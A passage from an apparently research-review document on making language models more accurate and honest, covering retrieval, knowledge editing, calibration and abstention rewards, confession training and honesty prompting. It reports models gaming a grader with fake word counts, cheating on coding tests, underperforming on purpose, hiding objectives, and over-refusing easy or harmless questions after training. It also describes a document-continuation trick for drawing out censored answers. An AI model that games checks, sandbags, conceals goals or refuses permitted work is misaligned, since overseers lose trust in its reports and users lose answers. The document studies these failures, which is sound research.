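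Hollinsworth and colleagues seem to favour attributing beliefs to the character. Their Bird Labs model organism promotes the company only to enterprise customers, and the probe rarely flagged its denials to users of the free service. They suggest that the "free-tier" character may really believe it has no hidden goal. But their definition also counts what a model says once the pressure is gone, and a model prompted to play a flat-earther says the Earth is round once the prompt is removed. The definition doesn't specify whether a character prompt is a kind of pressure or changes what the model believes.

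When a character is set up only by a prompt, the default assistant's beliefs seem a better standard than the character's for judging whether the model believes what it says. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models playing such characters usually gave up the false claims when challenged, which would be unlikely if their beliefs had really changed. The assistant's beliefs are also the more useful standard for someone getting medical advice from a chatbot that has slipped into playing a medieval physician. This may not hold for characters that developers have trained into a model.

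The probes that failed on the square brackets fail under any definition, because nobody in that test believes that 7 + 6 is 11. Running the probes from "Telling FIBS" on the same pairs of answers would show whether a larger and more varied collection of lies keeps them from confusing dishonesty with disobedience.

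## Methods that make models more accurate, calibrated and honest

A developer who finds that a chatbot wrongly gives Marta Ekdahl's birth year as 1874 still has to correct the error, and can try to change either what the model believes or what it says. Some changes do neither and only raise the model's score on a test.

### Looking facts up and checking the citations

The simplest way to fix a factual error is to give the model a page with the right answer. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives an error rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, on FActScore, which asks for biographies. With web access the rate was 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The gains were smaller on two sets of questions about concepts and objects, where the model rarely made mistakes even without web access.

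Retrieval is less reliable with weak models. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models on four sets of factual questions. Retrieved pages cut Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. With the pages, Llama 3.1 8B got more questions right (37.7% instead of 32.1%) but also slightly more wrong, because it abstained less often.

A developer can have a second model check the citations in a draft answer. The checker splits the draft into claims, opens the source cited for each one, and deletes or rewrites any claim the source doesn't support. HalluHard's judge, which works in much the same way, agreed with human annotators about 88% of the time. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, which is roughly the rate HalluHard found for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions. A checker that is right 88% of the time on both kinds of claim would delete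 26 of the 30 unsupported claims, along with 8 of the 70 supported ones. About 6% of the remaining claims would be unsupported. Opening and reading every source also makes answers slower and more expensive.

Neither step changes the model's weights. A model that learned the wrong year, 1874, from a misprint may output the correct year, 1884, while the right page is in its context window, then output 1874 again the next time the search fails.

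### Changing a stored fact

Knowledge editing methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit are designed to correct a fact inside the model by calculating a small change to the weights in a few layers. After the edit, the model should complete "Marta Ekdahl was born in" with 1884, and its other outputs should change as little as possible.

A corrected birth year should also change other answers. If Ekdahl published her first paper in 1909, the model should now say she was 25 at the time, not 35. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects, which include both wanted changes, such as her age, and damage to unrelated facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Roi Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic test of both kinds, a benchmark called RippleEdits.

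*SUIT* (2025) reports results on RippleEdits for three editing methods, including a new one also called SUIT. The researchers made 100 edits, one at a time, to facts about well-known subjects.

| Share of follow-up questions answered correctly | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the new fact | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Questions that combine it with another fact | 26% | 48% | 50% |
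| Other facts about the same subject, which should stay the same | 22% | 60% | 50% |

All three methods scored zero on a harder kind of combination, where the question starts from a different subject. An edited model therefore tends to resemble the model that says the sky is green but answers other questions as if it were blue.

The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar results from Cohen and colleagues' original study, in which models edited by changing their weights got fewer than half of the related facts right. Stating the correction in the prompt worked better. Edits were also more successful in larger models and for facts about obscure subjects.

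Edits can also damage knowledge that has no obvious connection to the target. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured this for unlearning, which aims to remove a subject rather than correct it. The researchers used eight methods to remove hazardous biology from a small Llama model, then tested the results with questions about less and less related topics. Every method did the most damage to knowledge closely related to the target. Removing virology, for example, can make a model worse at questions about allergies.

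*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that editing one fact in a model can disturb others far outside its subject area. This may be compatible with the results of Rinberg and colleagues, who measured distance by meaning, because two facts can be unrelated in meaning and still overlap inside the network. The paper uses that overlap to predict where the damage will appear. A developer who tests only related facts after an edit could miss some of the damage.

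Further training is the other way to change a stored fact, but it can make a model less accurate. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to factual questions and then tested it without retrieval. Its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, its right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%, and it stopped abstaining altogether. The model probably couldn't answer many of the training questions, so the training taught it to give an answer whether or not it knew one.

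Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents seem more promising. The method should work for true beliefs as well as false ones, and of these remedies it has the strongest evidence of changing what a model believes, because the beliefs it implanted mostly survived challenges. But generating 40,000 documents is a lot of work to teach a model a single fact, such as a botanist's birthday.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

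Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, set out to correct the overconfidence that models learn when only right answers earn a reward. They had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted a Brier-score penalty from the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose answers like this one are right with probability *p*. The average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward simplifies to

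*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the answer's real probability of being right. The model therefore scores highest when it gives its most probable answer and states its confidence accurately.

Suppose that a model gives 1874 a 60% chance of being Ekdahl's birth year and 1884 a 40% chance, and that its probabilities are correct over many such questions.

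| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 1874 | 90% | 0.27 |
| 1874 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 1874 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 1884 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 1492 | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows why the reward needs both parts. With only the Brier penalty, the honest answer would earn −0.24 on average, less than the zero the model would earn by giving an absurd year with no confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, can be exploited this way. A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it penalises uncertain answers so heavily that, even with the reward for correctness, "1874, 60% sure" would earn about −0.07 on average, which is still less than the zero for answering 1492 with no confidence.

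Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: right | Other tests: calibration error |
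|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, averaging 21 points, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

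The new model's answers also averaged 249 tokens instead of 92, because it wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis barely helped, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

This training mainly changes the model's stated confidence in its answers. A model that rates 1874 as the more likely year still answers 1874. Stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 50%, the level of random guessing, to 69%. Lowering every confidence figure by the same amount would have left that chance at 50%. *RL-ARC* (2026), a more recent method, also uses the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning.

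### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model with accurate confidence may still answer every question. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, with the confidence threshold set at 50%.

The training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is −0.5, so the model learns to abstain. If it contains one abstention and one right answer, the average is 0.5, so the model learns to answer. A reward that gives −1 for both abstaining and being wrong can't teach the model to abstain rather than answer wrongly, and models trained with it soon stopped abstaining.

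Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it use retrieved pages.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

After training with TruthRL, the model answered 76% of the questions, down from 92%, but got more right than before. Compared with the model that never abstained, which is the fairer comparison, its share of right answers was 3.7 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. Across all four sets of questions, the differences were 7.8 and 28.9 points. On questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other models were wrong nearly every time.

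Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. When that reward is *r*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

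They concluded that zero was best, but they scored all three models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which treats the two as equally important. The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, the most cautious model would score highest, with 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6 for the middle one.

Results from models this small may not hold for frontier models. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* announced "a significant step up on factuality" for a fast, inexpensive model. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reports that the model's factual error rate was 16.7% on an internal test with little reasoning, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor. The two models differ in many ways, so these figures don't show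 which change in training caused the improvement. They also don't show how many questions each model declined to answer.

A model's reported hallucination rate can improve without any change to the model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Between the 3:11 pm and 5:20 pm copies, Astra's listed rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Neither model had changed in that time, but Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance.

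### Confessions

A model can express accurate confidence and still conceal that it cheated. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit it. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a report that lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

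OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It couldn't count reliably, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to fool the grader. In its confession, it said it had missed the word counts. During the experiment, the grader became worse at spotting failures because the model was learning to trick it. The same weak grader also judged the confessions, yet the share of failures that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%.

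Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, use an example to explain why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly. On a hard programming task, an honest attempt might pass the tests 10% of the time and a trick might pass them 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also work 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can point to the exact line where it did so, which the judge can easily verify. If an honest admission convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more reward than a denial.

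Averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 22% if it broke them in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

Nearly all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confession training therefore doesn't help the misinformed model, which would sincerely report that it had given Ekdahl's birth year correctly.

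A more serious worry concerns models that do know what they got wrong. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a report of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the original answer. Because the judge has no answer key, a model that could predict which faults the judge would miss could confess only to the others and still get full marks, much like Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator. The scoring favours honesty only while models are bad at predicting what the judge will miss.

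It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from greater honesty. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, the main change was that the model more often named a bad behaviour as a failure, where before it had said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. More careful reporting would produce the same change. On a test of deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

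OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour, not prevent it. But confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the main answer, so it could have side effects. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by keeping the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model writes its main answer.

### Training and prompting models to be honest

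In November 2025, Anthropic compared ways of making models honest on 32 model organisms with different kinds of dishonesty. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, one of the simplest methods worked best. The researchers fine-tuned the models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, using examples unrelated to the tests. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%, the best result, though the models were still dishonest about a third of the time. Directly altering the models' activations did worse.

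*AI Safety at the Frontier* also describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The model then admitted to hidden objectives when questioned, which it had never done before, but it kept pursuing them. Such training also risks teaching a model to confess to faults it doesn't have, as Llama 3.3 70B already did in tests by Cooney and colleagues.

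Models that researchers have trained to lie may differ from models that became dishonest in other ways. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore uses Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political subjects. Its 90 questions cover topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models usually refused or answered falsely, but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had the information.

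Three methods worked most reliably. The first was honesty fine-tuning on unrelated subjects. The second was putting 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions in the context window; adding more didn't necessarily help. The third was dropping the chat format and having the model continue a document that quoted a censored chatbot's refusal, called for a more objective answer, and ended with "Unbiased AI:". The model then answered as the unbiased AI and gave many more facts. The most effective methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false statements.

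These methods change a model's statements without changing its knowledge. The document does this by giving the model a different character to play, so it may be more useful to an investigator than to someone who wants an honest assistant.

One negative result is a reason for caution about fine-tuning. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training a model on reasoning that ended in either a true or a false answer, then testing it on questions including Casademunt and colleagues'. Training changed the model's behaviour by the same amount whether the answers were true or false. The training was of a different kind from Anthropic's, and the result doesn't show that Anthropic's gains came from something other than honesty. But anyone who reports that honesty training works should repeat it with false answers and check that the improvement disappears.

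Changing the prompt takes much less work than retraining. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a programming model with 32 billion weights on MASK, the benchmark that tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure. The researchers noticed that the model usually gave a dishonest answer when its reasoning didn't mention the conflict between its instructions and its knowledge. So they wrote a system prompt requiring the model to first describe the request, then check whether complying would contradict what it knew, debate any conflict openly, and explain its decision.

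The prompt raised the model's normalised honesty score from 44.8% to 56.8%. The normalised score leaves out cases where the test couldn't establish what the model believed, but counts evasions as honest. The new prompt also included an instruction to check whether the request violated any content policy, which might well lead the model to decline more requests. Some of the 12-point gain could therefore come from more evasions rather than more truthful answers.

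Meta also found that the score depended on whether the grader saw the model's reasoning. With the original prompt, the score was 44.8% when the grader read only the final answer and 55.5% when it also read the reasoning, because the model often revealed what it knew there. Showing the grader the reasoning raised the score almost as much as the new prompt did, but it didn't make the final answers more honest, so it doesn't help users who see only those answers.

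### When one improvement causes another problem

Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could easily answer. R-Tuning, an older method that Wei and colleagues used for comparison, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. They classed a question as one the model couldn't answer if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the share it got right fell from 83% to 2.4%. TruthRL didn't have this effect, probably because it also penalises a model for abstaining when some of its other attempts are right. The model trained with TruthRL got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

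Training against sycophancy has similar risks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes consistency training, a Google method that teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt includes an irrelevant cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion. This raised the share of answers that were not swayed by the user's opinion from about 73% to 90% without reducing accuracy. When the researchers used the method to stop Gemini 2.5 Flash from complying with disguised harmful requests, the attacks' success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, with the share falling from 95% to about 75%.

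Consistency training also can't correct a false belief. It trains the model to stick to the answer it gives when asked the plain question. If that answer is wrong, say 1874, the model learns to repeat it even to a user who has seen the correct date in the parish register.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* distinguishes seven ways in which a model can fail to seek the truth, and reports a broader search for methods that reduce them all. Reducing one kind of failure did little to reduce the others, and only well-designed system prompts helped with all seven. Meta's four steps are a prompt of this kind, but Meta doesn't know whether they make Code World Model worse at writing code.
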